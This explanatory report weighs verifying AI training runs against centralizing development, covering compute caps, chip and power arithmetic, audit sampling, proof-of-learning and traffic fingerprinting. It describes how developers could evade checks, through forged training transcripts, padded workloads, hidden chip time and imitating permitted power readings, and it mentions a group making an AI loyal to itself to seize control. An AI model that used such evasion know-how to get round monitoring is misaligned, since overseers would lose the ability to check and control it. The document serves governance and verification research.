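# Verifying other actors' AI training runs as an alternative to centralizing AI development

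## What is a training run, and what could an outsider check about it?

AI verification means checking whether a company or government follows rules it has accepted about building or using AI. The rules discussed here limit training, the process that produces a new AI model. Researchers have drafted several international agreements with such limits, and each has to deal with mistrust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI work if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, since restraining only itself would put it at a disadvantage.

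One way around the mistrust is to centralize development, so that only one project may train the most capable models. The United States and China could, for example, run a laboratory together, with all others barred from work at that scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions a joint global project among the proposed responses to AI risk, but proposes instead a treaty that would cap the size of training runs and send inspectors to check. The treaty is strict, but it would not centralize development, because any number of laboratories in any country could keep training models below the cap. How far checking can replace a single project depends on what an outsider can find out about a training run.

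### Training, chips and FLOP

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out random. A computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates whether to raise or lower each number to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. It then repeats the process with the next batch. A training run is this whole computation, which produces a new or substantially better model. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a large, general collection of data, followed by post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference and does not change the parameters.

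Almost all of the computation in a training run is multiplication and addition of floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations performed per second. A compute cap limits the total FLOP, and a run above the limit is banned or needs permission.

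Ordinary processors are too slow for training runs large enough to worry governments, so developers use AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of these operations at once. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The capacity of any set of AI chips can be given in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. A data center houses the chips in servers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and a fast internal network. The chips need this network because they split the work of a large run and have to keep exchanging results.

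Proposals differ on which computation to count toward a training run's total. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend counting the large pre-training run and leaving out later adjustments. Scher and colleagues also count post-training, and set a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the broadest count in the appendixes to his *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He includes every computation on which the model depends, including preparing its data and training any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then 10^24 to train a small one to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. The small model's own training used only 10^24 FLOP, but its total by Aguirre's count is slightly more than 10^26. An inspector applying his rule would therefore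 need a record of the earlier computation the model depends on, as well as a measurement of the last run.

### How many chips a large run takes

Chips never work at full speed for a whole run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Assume that 40 percent of an H100's theoretical speed goes into useful work. This is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measured average. The chip then does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives roughly 3.5×10^19 FLOP per chip per day, and so

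10^26 FLOP ÷ (3.5×10^19 FLOP per chip-day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer can divide those chip-days however it likes, such as by using 29,000 chips for 100 days or about 8,000 chips for a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times smaller and needs about 290 chips for 100 days.

The chip count depends on the assumed utilization. At 50 percent utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 23,000 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000. The same chip does arithmetic about twice as fast on shorter, 8-bit numbers, which would halve that number. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts every operation in full, regardless of number length, so that a developer cannot lower its declared total by switching formats. These changes alter the chip count by less than a factor of ten, while the proposed caps differ by much more than that.

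*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts power draw at about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 29,000-chip run would draw about 29 megawatts continuously, and the 290-chip run about 0.3 megawatts.

### Why watch the hardware

Checking directly whether a model is dangerous would be better, but nobody can do that reliably yet. Many properties of advanced models are hard to verify even for the people who built them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board lists some things an outsider could verify now or soon: how much computing power a developer has, how it divides that power between training and inference, where its computers are, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed agreed safety tests.

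Hardware attracts the most attention because it is physical. A cluster of 29,000 chips needs a building, cooling and a substation's worth of power, whereas code and data can be copied in minutes and fit on a pocket-sized disk. Baker and colleagues considered whether inspectors could track something else, such as electricity or algorithms, but concluded that electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space.

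An inspector trying to count new AI chips can also start with a short list of factories, because few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten count one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML in the Netherlands), three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and one company that makes almost all the advanced logic chips (TSMC in Taiwan).

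These advantages apply only to large runs. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because a hundred high-end gaming graphics cards match about 33 H100s. A rule that covered tens of AI chips would also have to cover ordinary people's computers. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group to which Scher and colleagues belong. Finding a hall full of AI chips therefore doesn't show whether its owner is serving customers, training a permitted model or training a forbidden one.

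### Provers and verifiers

Research on this problem borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it followed the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks. If inspectors from China visited an American company's data center, the company would be the prover and the inspectors the verifier. The prover starts with most of the advantages. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, assumes that the prover controls its machines' workload, number formats and clock speeds, while the verifier sees only power meter readings.

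A cryptographic commitment lets an outsider check whether a developer has changed a record. The developer first hands over a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the record, and any later edit to the record would produce a different hash. For example, a developer could hash its training log every evening and give inspectors only the hash. If the inspectors asked for the log a year later, an altered version would not match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole data center. The verifier would hash and timestamp all traffic between the building and the outside world, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

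An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its own identity, software or activity. For example, a chip might sign a message that identifies the firmware it started up with, and a verifier who knows the chip's public key could confirm that the message came from that chip. The signature is evidence of the message's origin only while the matching private key stays secret inside the chip, because anyone who extracts the key can use it to sign any message.

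Commitments and attestations protect a statement against later changes and forgery, but they don't ensure that it is true or complete. A developer can commit to a false log, and an undeclared chip provides no attestation.

### Three separate checks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task according to where a chip is when the cheating starts. Their division, which builds on the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, has three parts:

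1. Chips in monitored facilities do only what the agreement allows.
2. New chips go from the factory into monitored facilities.
3. No stock of existing chips large enough for a forbidden run is missing from the system.

The parts require different people and tools. For the first, inspectors need cameras, meters, logs and perhaps functions built into the chips. For the second, they need to track goods from a handful of factories, and the third is closer to detective work. If inspectors cannot work out what a known data center is doing, they can insist on cutting its power, and if they lose track of new chips, the parties can halt production. Both steps would be very expensive. The third part has no similar fallback, because inspectors cannot switch off a data center they have not found.

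*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already combined the first two parts. It proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, that developers keep records good enough to explain each snapshot, and that governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody builds up a large untracked stock. Supply-chain monitoring works best for chips made after it begins. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist, and the 29,000 chips in the worked example are about one in 700 of those. This is why old chips are treated as a separate problem.

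Baker and colleagues divide the task differently, in a way that is more useful inside a known data center. An operator there can break the rules in three ways: it can describe a run falsely, describe a forbidden run truthfully and hope that nobody notices, or report its permitted work accurately and use the remaining chip-hours for something else. Each needs its own check, and a fourth check covers undeclared clusters, whether their chips are old or new.

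A developer who cheats will pick the easiest route, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. Small evasions can also add up. A developer might do half of a forbidden run during spare hours at a declared site and the other half on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each check at perhaps half the overall limit.

### How far apart the proposed caps are

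The difficulty of all three checks depends on how large a run must be to be forbidden, and the proposals do not agree on that size even roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the caps from eight proposals and found that four give a number. Two of those four were mentioned above, and the others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns of the table below apply the 40 percent assumption and the 10-megawatt figure from above.

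| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Permission or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s to reach the ban in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 | 290 MW |

The second row is less firm than it looks, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Existing law uses such numbers in much the same way. Authors also change their proposals. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended a global cap of 10^24 in *Taking control*, a thousandth of the figure now listed for Miotti.

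To enforce a cap of 10^27, inspectors would have to notice a hidden project on the scale of a large power station's customer, while a cap of 10^24 would require them to notice a few hundred chips. Those chips would cost about $9 million at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues (about $500,000 for 16 H100s). MIRI concedes, in a post explaining its choice, that a higher cap would be easier to monitor. It chose a low one because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs and better algorithms keep lowering the amount.

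MIRI's draft is meant to make up for this by limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. At the rate assumed here, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's figure is two years, which implies that each chip works about 2.5 times as fast. Either would be an extraordinarily long run. But the same 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which developers must report a run and get approval under the draft, in about 18 days. Enforcing that lower threshold therefore depends a good deal on owners reporting their own runs.

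## Which purposes of a single AI project could verification serve instead?

Most people who want a single AI project have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, which would be better than people at all of it. They hope that a single project would end the race between developers, be able to stop at a dangerous point, protect model weights from theft, and control who uses the models. Verifying separate developers' training runs could do much to reduce racing and make stopping possible. It would help prevent theft only if inspectors also checked security, and it would hardly affect who uses the models.

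A government may also centralize AI development to reach AGI before its rivals. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that such a program could bring forward growth in the size of training runs by two years. Verification cannot serve this purpose, because it is meant to let rivals hold back together.

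### Racing and stopping

Two laboratories that each expect the other to move first have a reason to skimp on safety tests. Merging them removes that reason. So does a cap on the size of training runs, if both trust the method for verifying compliance, because neither then falls behind by staying below the cap. The laboratories can still compete in other ways, such as on products and algorithms.

A national project would end only the race among domestic developers. In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a merger of all western AGI projects. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, which could let it slow down later. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. Hadshar and Davidson could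 not tell whether a merger would make the race between the two countries better or worse. A verified agreement between the two countries would address that race directly.

Neither the United States nor China could hold back alone for long. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates about a year, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and would lose that source.

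Stopping AI development is simpler in a single project, where one board can order it. With separate developers, someone has to write a rule and check that each developer obeys it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, suggests placing auditors inside American companies to check how they divide their computing power. In a full pause, all computing power would go to serving customers with existing models. In a slowdown, at least 70 percent might go to customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company must publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Each company would keep its staff and its models.

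Such checks can show that developers have stopped, but somebody still has to decide when they should. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's larger international plan, objects that the plan describes at length how governments would see all computing but includes no procedure for making decisions. A single project would at least have a board to decide when to stop, though the board might not use its power. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that centralized to beat China could find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time.

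A commenter on their note gave another reason to want few projects. If each attempt to build AGI carries a 5 percent risk of producing a system that nobody can control, three independent attempts carry a risk of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Davidson replied that more attempts also make it more likely that some laboratory finds a way to make AI safe and shares it. Whichever of them is right, verification could help regulators limit the number of attempts. A cap that everyone obeys keeps the number at zero, and if regulators later permit some runs, the number depends on how many permits they grant, not on how many companies exist.

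### Theft and use

Whoever steals a model's weights gets the model without doing the training run. A single project would give spies fewer security systems to target, and it would probably have more money and government help to strengthen them. But it would also attract more determined attacks, as Hadshar and Davidson note. If it grew large enough, it might also have more people and buildings to protect than several small projects. The same commenter used invented numbers to illustrate the case for merging. If spies have a 50 percent chance against one project, and a 33 percent chance against each of three because they must divide their effort, they get at least one of the three models about 70 percent of the time.

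A compute cap would not prevent the theft of model weights, since a laboratory could stay far below the cap and still keep its weights on a badly protected server. Governments would have to set security rules as well. Inspectors could check many of these rules because the rules concern physical things, like the capacity of the cables that leave a building or whether guards search visitors for storage devices. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is already enough to build data centers that protect finished models from the most capable foreign spies. If one project can build them, several can, at a higher total cost. But the AI Futures Project considers American developers far from secure against a foreign state.

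A single owner has the clearest advantage over verification in controlling how models are used. It can refuse customers, forbid particular uses and withhold a model altogether. Inspecting training doesn't reveal what people ask a finished model to do. An inspector might confirm that a data center is serving customers and still not know whether one of those customers is designing a weapon. Finding out would require monitoring the requests themselves, which is much more intrusive.

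Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that controls training, to try to stop development before anyone creates a model that is dangerous merely to run. They warn that if someone does train such a model, governments will have to control inference too. Verifying training runs can therefore limit dangerous uses by preventing dangerous models from being created, but it offers little once such a model exists.

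### The power of a single project

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to centralizing is the power it would give to whoever runs the project. A merger would hand one organization the chips and staff of all its former rivals. It would also remove the outside experts who have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be left with weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the government than several companies could, if only because there is just one president to deal with, and this would leave fewer independent centers of power. At worst, a small group could secretly make the AI loyal to itself and use it to seize permanent control.

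The project's designers could build in safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or forbidding it to lobby politicians. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, but the leaders of a monopoly could drop a safeguard once they were powerful enough to ignore complaints.

They call the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad". They say they could be wrong if only a single project can protect its weights, if regulators fail to slow the race between companies, if China lacks the chips to respond to an American merger, or if the danger of losing control of AI outweighs the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone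 who put it at 50 percent could agree with everything they say about power and still prefer a single project.

They also think that the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In their example of a good arrangement with several developers, a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. That body would need verification to know whether anyone had trained one without approval.

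### The case for a joint project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* takes the other side, also tentatively. Its concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research build better AI systems, which speed up the research further. At that stage even a pause of a few months could be very valuable, and a monopolist can pause without being overtaken.

Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), gives the reason for sharing the monopoly among governments. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI might gain such a lead that it effectively governs the world. A coalition of democracies would be safer in that position than a company or a single state, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. This is a gap in the case for verification, because inspectors can keep everyone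 below a limit but don't settle who should control the model when somebody is eventually permitted to exceed it.

The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including the countries most important to chipmaking, except Taiwan. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes, which the founders could just reach if they all agreed. Half of the computing would be in the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that shut down the data centers.

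This monopoly would still need verification, because someone would have to look for forbidden training runs outside the project. Member countries could train their own models up to 10^27 FLOP. Larger runs would require the project's approval and oversight, to confirm that the new model could not do much AI research by itself. Countries outside the project would get a share of the benefits only if they had verifiably kept to the same limit.

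The author has since grown more hesitant, explaining in a footnote that a software-only intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be mild and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people intend.

### Is strict regulation the same thing?

Hadshar and Davidson said that regulation could restrain several competing projects. The commenter who worried about the number of attempts had a more basic objection to this. He expected weak regulation to fail, and thought that regulation strong enough to succeed would itself be a form of centralization, because it would need some central authority to decide who may train which models, when, and by what methods.

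Davidson answered that he and Hadshar use the word for an arrangement in which only one project does pre-training. They do not count rules that enforce safe practice or require permission for new runs, because their worry about power is that one project would have sole control of an extremely powerful technology.

The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates the power to refuse a training run from the power of owning a model. A regulator with only the first power would have no superhuman system to carry out its plans if it became corrupt. But the commenter is right that the power to refuse is itself centralized and could be abused, for example to favor one company. The dispute is also partly about how much to centralize. In a later comment, Davidson still preferred two projects to one, but he also preferred two to six because he had become more worried about racing.

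### Designs that combine the two

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would gather AI chips in monitored facilities but leave the laboratories separate. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful states could join, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Owners would have to move every cluster above the treaty's 16-chip limit into a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Companies could keep running today's models.

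The treaty would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, because such algorithms would weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues expect that compliance could be checked, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and compare what they say with intelligence reports. The restrictions might last for decades. One possible condition for lifting them is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution, so under their proposal verification could come before a joint project instead of replacing it.

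In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends ways to make a US government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should put AGI under its direct control. One of her seven recommendations is a separate program, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI. Its staff would work outside the core project, with less strict security clearances, so that they could cooperate with other countries. Centralizing domestic development would still leave the United States with a foreign rival. She argues that the government may discover that it can't build AGI safely and want an agreement with China, which would be hard to sustain unless each side could check on the other.

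The most detailed plan to keep developers separate is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 under the name "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and most of the extra time goes into making AI safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and put nearly all chips in data centers that each side can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to train models there, under a capability ceiling that rises at the same pace in both countries. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising for some years at roughly the level of the best human experts.

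Plan A is about as far from a single project as a strict agreement can be. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check, so there is no single regulator either. Companies would have to publish their AI research, which makes checking easier and lets competitors catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he considers a monopoly on AI terrible, whether a company or a president holds it. He and his coauthors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

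One reader who commented on the plan's announcement doubted that the plan could stay decentralized. He argued that a government would hardly leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed superintelligence was close and dangerous enough to justify a deal with China. Verification technology does not prevent a government from taking over its own companies, so the plan depends on governments choosing not to.

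### How quickly inspectors must notice

Inspectors will never catch every violation, and they don't need to. A company that exceeds the cap by one percent gains almost nothing. Verification is adequate if it reveals any violation large enough to matter before the cheater's lead becomes decisive, meaning too great for the others to undo. The others also need time to agree on what has happened and act on it, so the requirement is

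time to detect + time to respond < time until the lead is decisive.

How long an investigation can take depends heavily on who is cheating. The AI Futures Project expects the parties to Plan A to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organization calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An investigation lasting two or three years would be fast enough against such a project.

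A government that turned its declared data centers to forbidden work would have far more chips and need far less time. Davidson examines this danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building data centers, so computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies that estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

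| Year in which the deal fails | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Speed of the explosion (2030 = 1) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | about 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 | about 15 hours |

Monthly inspections might be adequate in 2030 but would come too late in 2033. By 2040, only continuous monitoring with an almost immediate response would be enough, so Plan A would let each country destroy the other's data centers at short notice. These figures are rough, and Davidson acknowledges that a shortage of computing power might prevent any intelligence explosion on the current path. In that case, he argues, the accumulated chips could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

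Faster AI research shortens the time available to detect and respond to a violation, even without an intelligence explosion. This is already a practical concern. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has published an assessment of how AI research was accelerating at Anthropic in October 2026. Suppose a lead becomes decisive after what used to be 12 months of progress. If inspectors need three months to notice a violation and governments need three more to respond, they have six months to spare. If research moves twice as fast, the same progress takes only six months, which leaves no spare time. A hidden project with few chips would gain less from this speedup, because AIs that do research also need chips to run on.

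Governments can also gain time by keeping less hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this option, mainly to preserve the economic value of existing models, and accept that a country could break out sooner. Davidson leans toward a middle course, in which countries stop adding chips and let capability rise slowly through better software. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, so this approach would give inspectors more time at known sites while increasing the risk from hidden ones.

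## How can a developer prove what its chips computed without revealing its secrets?

The simplest way to find out which programs a data center's chips ran would be to read the developer's code, data and weights, but no company would show those to a rival government. Most proposals therefore use a routine that resembles a financial audit:

1. The developer keeps a record of each piece of work, including the program, its inputs and its results. For a training run, the record also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals.
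2. The developer immediately gives the verifier a commitment to each record, but keeps the record itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the commitments at random.
4. The developer loads the matching records into a small, sealed computing facility that both sides have inspected. The facility confirms that the records fit the commitments, repeats the computation and compares the results.
5. The only thing that leaves the facility is a verdict on whether the results matched and whether the rules allowed the work.

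The developer cannot know in advance which records the verifier will pick, and cannot rewrite a record after it has been picked. The audit can show that declared work happened as declared. To rule out an undeclared run, the developer must also show that its declared work used up nearly all of its chips' time.

### From proving ownership to proving compliance

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", which would let a developer prove that it had trained a model and that a rival claiming the same model had not. As Shavit summarizes the method, the developer saves its settings, the order of its training data and a checkpoint every k steps. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the k steps on the same data. If W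 stands for the recorded weights and W′ for the repeated ones, the segment passes when

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε,

meaning that the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance. The tolerance allows for slight differences between two runs of the same steps. Other researchers later found ways to fake records that pass this test.

Shavit adapted the method in 2023 to detect developers hiding forbidden runs. This is harder than catching someone who stole a model, because the developer has the model's real history as well as its finished weights, and might use more computing to fake a history than it used for the run. Shavit's scheme therefore requires the records to explain snapshots of the chips' memory, which firmware would take at random moments, storing only a hash of each. The record for a snapshot, which Shavit calls a "training transcript", consists of the settings,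 the ordered data and the checkpoints that led to those weights. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the model's weights, but that part contains millions of numbers, so a different training history is very unlikely to produce the same ones.

Inspectors would then need to find only one chip that took part in the forbidden run. Shavit calculated that if a developer owned 100,000 chips and used about 4,000 of them at full speed for a year on a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, 60 chip inspections over the year would give a 90 percent chance of finding an incriminating hash. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 770 inspections. He estimated that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021, could check 10 million chips worldwide for runs of that size. The scheme is weak close to the cap, because a hash stored before a run crosses the cap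 isn't evidence of a violation. Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the cap.

In 2023, Choi and colleagues tested ways of exposing false transcripts. Baker and colleagues, who built on that work in 2025, explain that running a transcript must give the claimed results, and that nobody should be able to produce the transcript without doing the training. Rerunning segments of the training tests only the first condition. For the second, Choi and colleagues proposed taking the starting weights and the order of the data from a random source that the verifier can check, so that a cheater cannot choose them to reach a particular result. They also checked whether each checkpoint had partly memorized the data it had just been trained on, as real checkpoints do.

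Few experiments have tested these defenses. A developer also cannot fix a random data order in advance when the model generates its own data during training, as in much of reinforcement learning (training in which a model makes attempts and learns from their scores). But Baker and colleagues argue that if a developer has to account for nearly all of its chip-hours, it will not have enough left for a forgery that requires heavy computation. This makes the case that worried Shavit much less likely at a known site.

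### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest record, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which 0.1 percent of the records are misreported and 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of detecting it. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, assumes that 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. At that volume, the verifier could check one request in five million and still have a 96 percent chance of detecting the same rate of misreporting.

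A large training run is easier to find than scattered false answers. Over 100 days at a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization would take up 29 percent of the chip time. If the developer disguised the whole run as permitted work, and each record covered the same amount of chip time, ten checks would have a 97 percent chance of finding a false record. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.29 percent of the chip time, and a 94 percent chance of finding it would require 1,000 checks.

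The formula assumes that the verifier chooses which records to check at random, after receiving the commitments, and that the developer cannot predict or influence the choice. It also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If half of the false records passed, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

Checking a sample also assumes that the deception affects many records. A developer could present parts of different training runs as one continuous run, in which only the joins are false. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 3,200 checks will find it only 27 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want to run tests that take little compute on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights, as well as fully recomputing a few.

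An audit may deter cheating even if it is not certain to detect it. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for someone who cheats only when they are likely to escape notice. If 0.1 percent of records are misreported, an audit of 1,000 records has a 63 percent chance of detecting it. A government that cheated at that rate through three such audits would have only a 5 percent chance of escaping all of them.

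### Accounting for the chip-hours

Random checks cover only recorded work, so compute accounting is meant to show that too little chip time is left over for an unrecorded run. The same site has 10 million chip-days available over 100 days. The table shows how many of them a forbidden run would need, and therefore what share the developer has to account for.

| Size of forbidden run (FLOP) | Chip-days at 40% utilization | Share to explain | Share to explain if the cheater reached 100% utilization |
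|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | over 71% | 88% |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | about 97% | 98.8% |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | about 99.7% | 99.9% |

No real run reaches 100 percent, so the last column is a safe upper bound, and a sensible requirement lies between the two. The requirement becomes stricter as the developer or country gets more chips. A country with ten such sites has 100 million chip-days, and would have to explain 97 percent of them to rule out 10^26 FLOP. Unexplained chip time also adds up. If 1 percent of one site's chip time goes unexplained for a year, that is enough for about 1.3×10^25 FLOP.

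To find out how much chip time was available, inspectors could put electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server, and use cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. Working out how much time the declared work should have taken is harder. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task and the code. They suggest assuming that the developer worked efficiently:

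chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed in FLOP per hour × best achievable utilization).

Suppose a developer honestly declares a permitted run of 10^26 FLOP, which took 2.9 million chip-days at 40 percent utilization. If the verifier thinks 50 percent was achievable, it will credit the run with only 2.3 million chip-days, leaving 600,000 unexplained. That is 6 percent of the site's total and enough for a second run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, but the developer may simply have written slow code. Verifiers could help honest developers speed up their code, as Baker and colleagues propose, but that would mean giving a rival technical help.

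The verifier could estimate the number of operations from power readings instead of assuming a level of efficiency, but the energy used per operation varies with the number format, clock speed, memory traffic and temperature. It could also compare the rise and fall of power use with the pattern that the declared program should produce. All of these methods have sizable errors. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, for example, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day alone.

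A dishonest developer could also overstate how much computing its declared work required. Recomputation can expose some of this, especially if the developer must supply intermediate results as well as final ones. A search for duplicates can expose work declared twice. Baker and colleagues think the hardest variant to detect is a program padded with useless operations.

The verifier can also check for hidden work by filling a machine's free memory with random data and then demanding randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. If hidden work had taken up some of that memory, the machine would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere and answer late. Experiments are at an early stage, and Cankaya's overview reports no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network.

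Compute accounting is therefore much better suited to high caps than to low ones. At a single large site, even with an error of several percent, inspectors could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP. To enforce MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, they would have to explain all but 0.3 percent of the chip time, and Meta saw more daily variation than that in an ordinary run.

### Telling training from inference

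Some rules, such as the full pause suggested by the AI Futures Project, require inspectors only to tell training from inference. They might recognize training by its physical traces. During training, but not inference, chips repeatedly combine the weight changes each has calculated, which produces regular bursts of traffic between the chips.

Workload classification uses traces such as power draw and data movement to sort activity into types. Cankaya's overview describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li gave an AI model readings of a machine's power, utilization, memory, clock speed and temperature. The model classified the machine's activity as training or inference and estimated the size of the model running on the machine. An operator could try to fool such a classifier by imitating the readings of permitted work.

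Baker and colleagues treat classification as supporting evidence, because it is too coarse to show which model a developer trained or whether it had permission. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because much of the run is inference, in which the model generates attempts before its weights are updated. Recomputation gives firmer evidence. If a verifier can reproduce a sample of customer requests with the declared model, and those requests account for the site's chip time, the site had no chip time left for a large training run, regardless of the power readings.

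### Fingerprinting the traffic

In the basic audit, the developer decides what to record, but a network tap gives the verifier evidence that the developer did not select. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, describes a gateway that hashes a data center's traffic and sits behind the point where incoming traffic loses its outer encryption. The gateway would send the verifier only hashes of the packets' contents, and the developer would store the contents in case of a later challenge.

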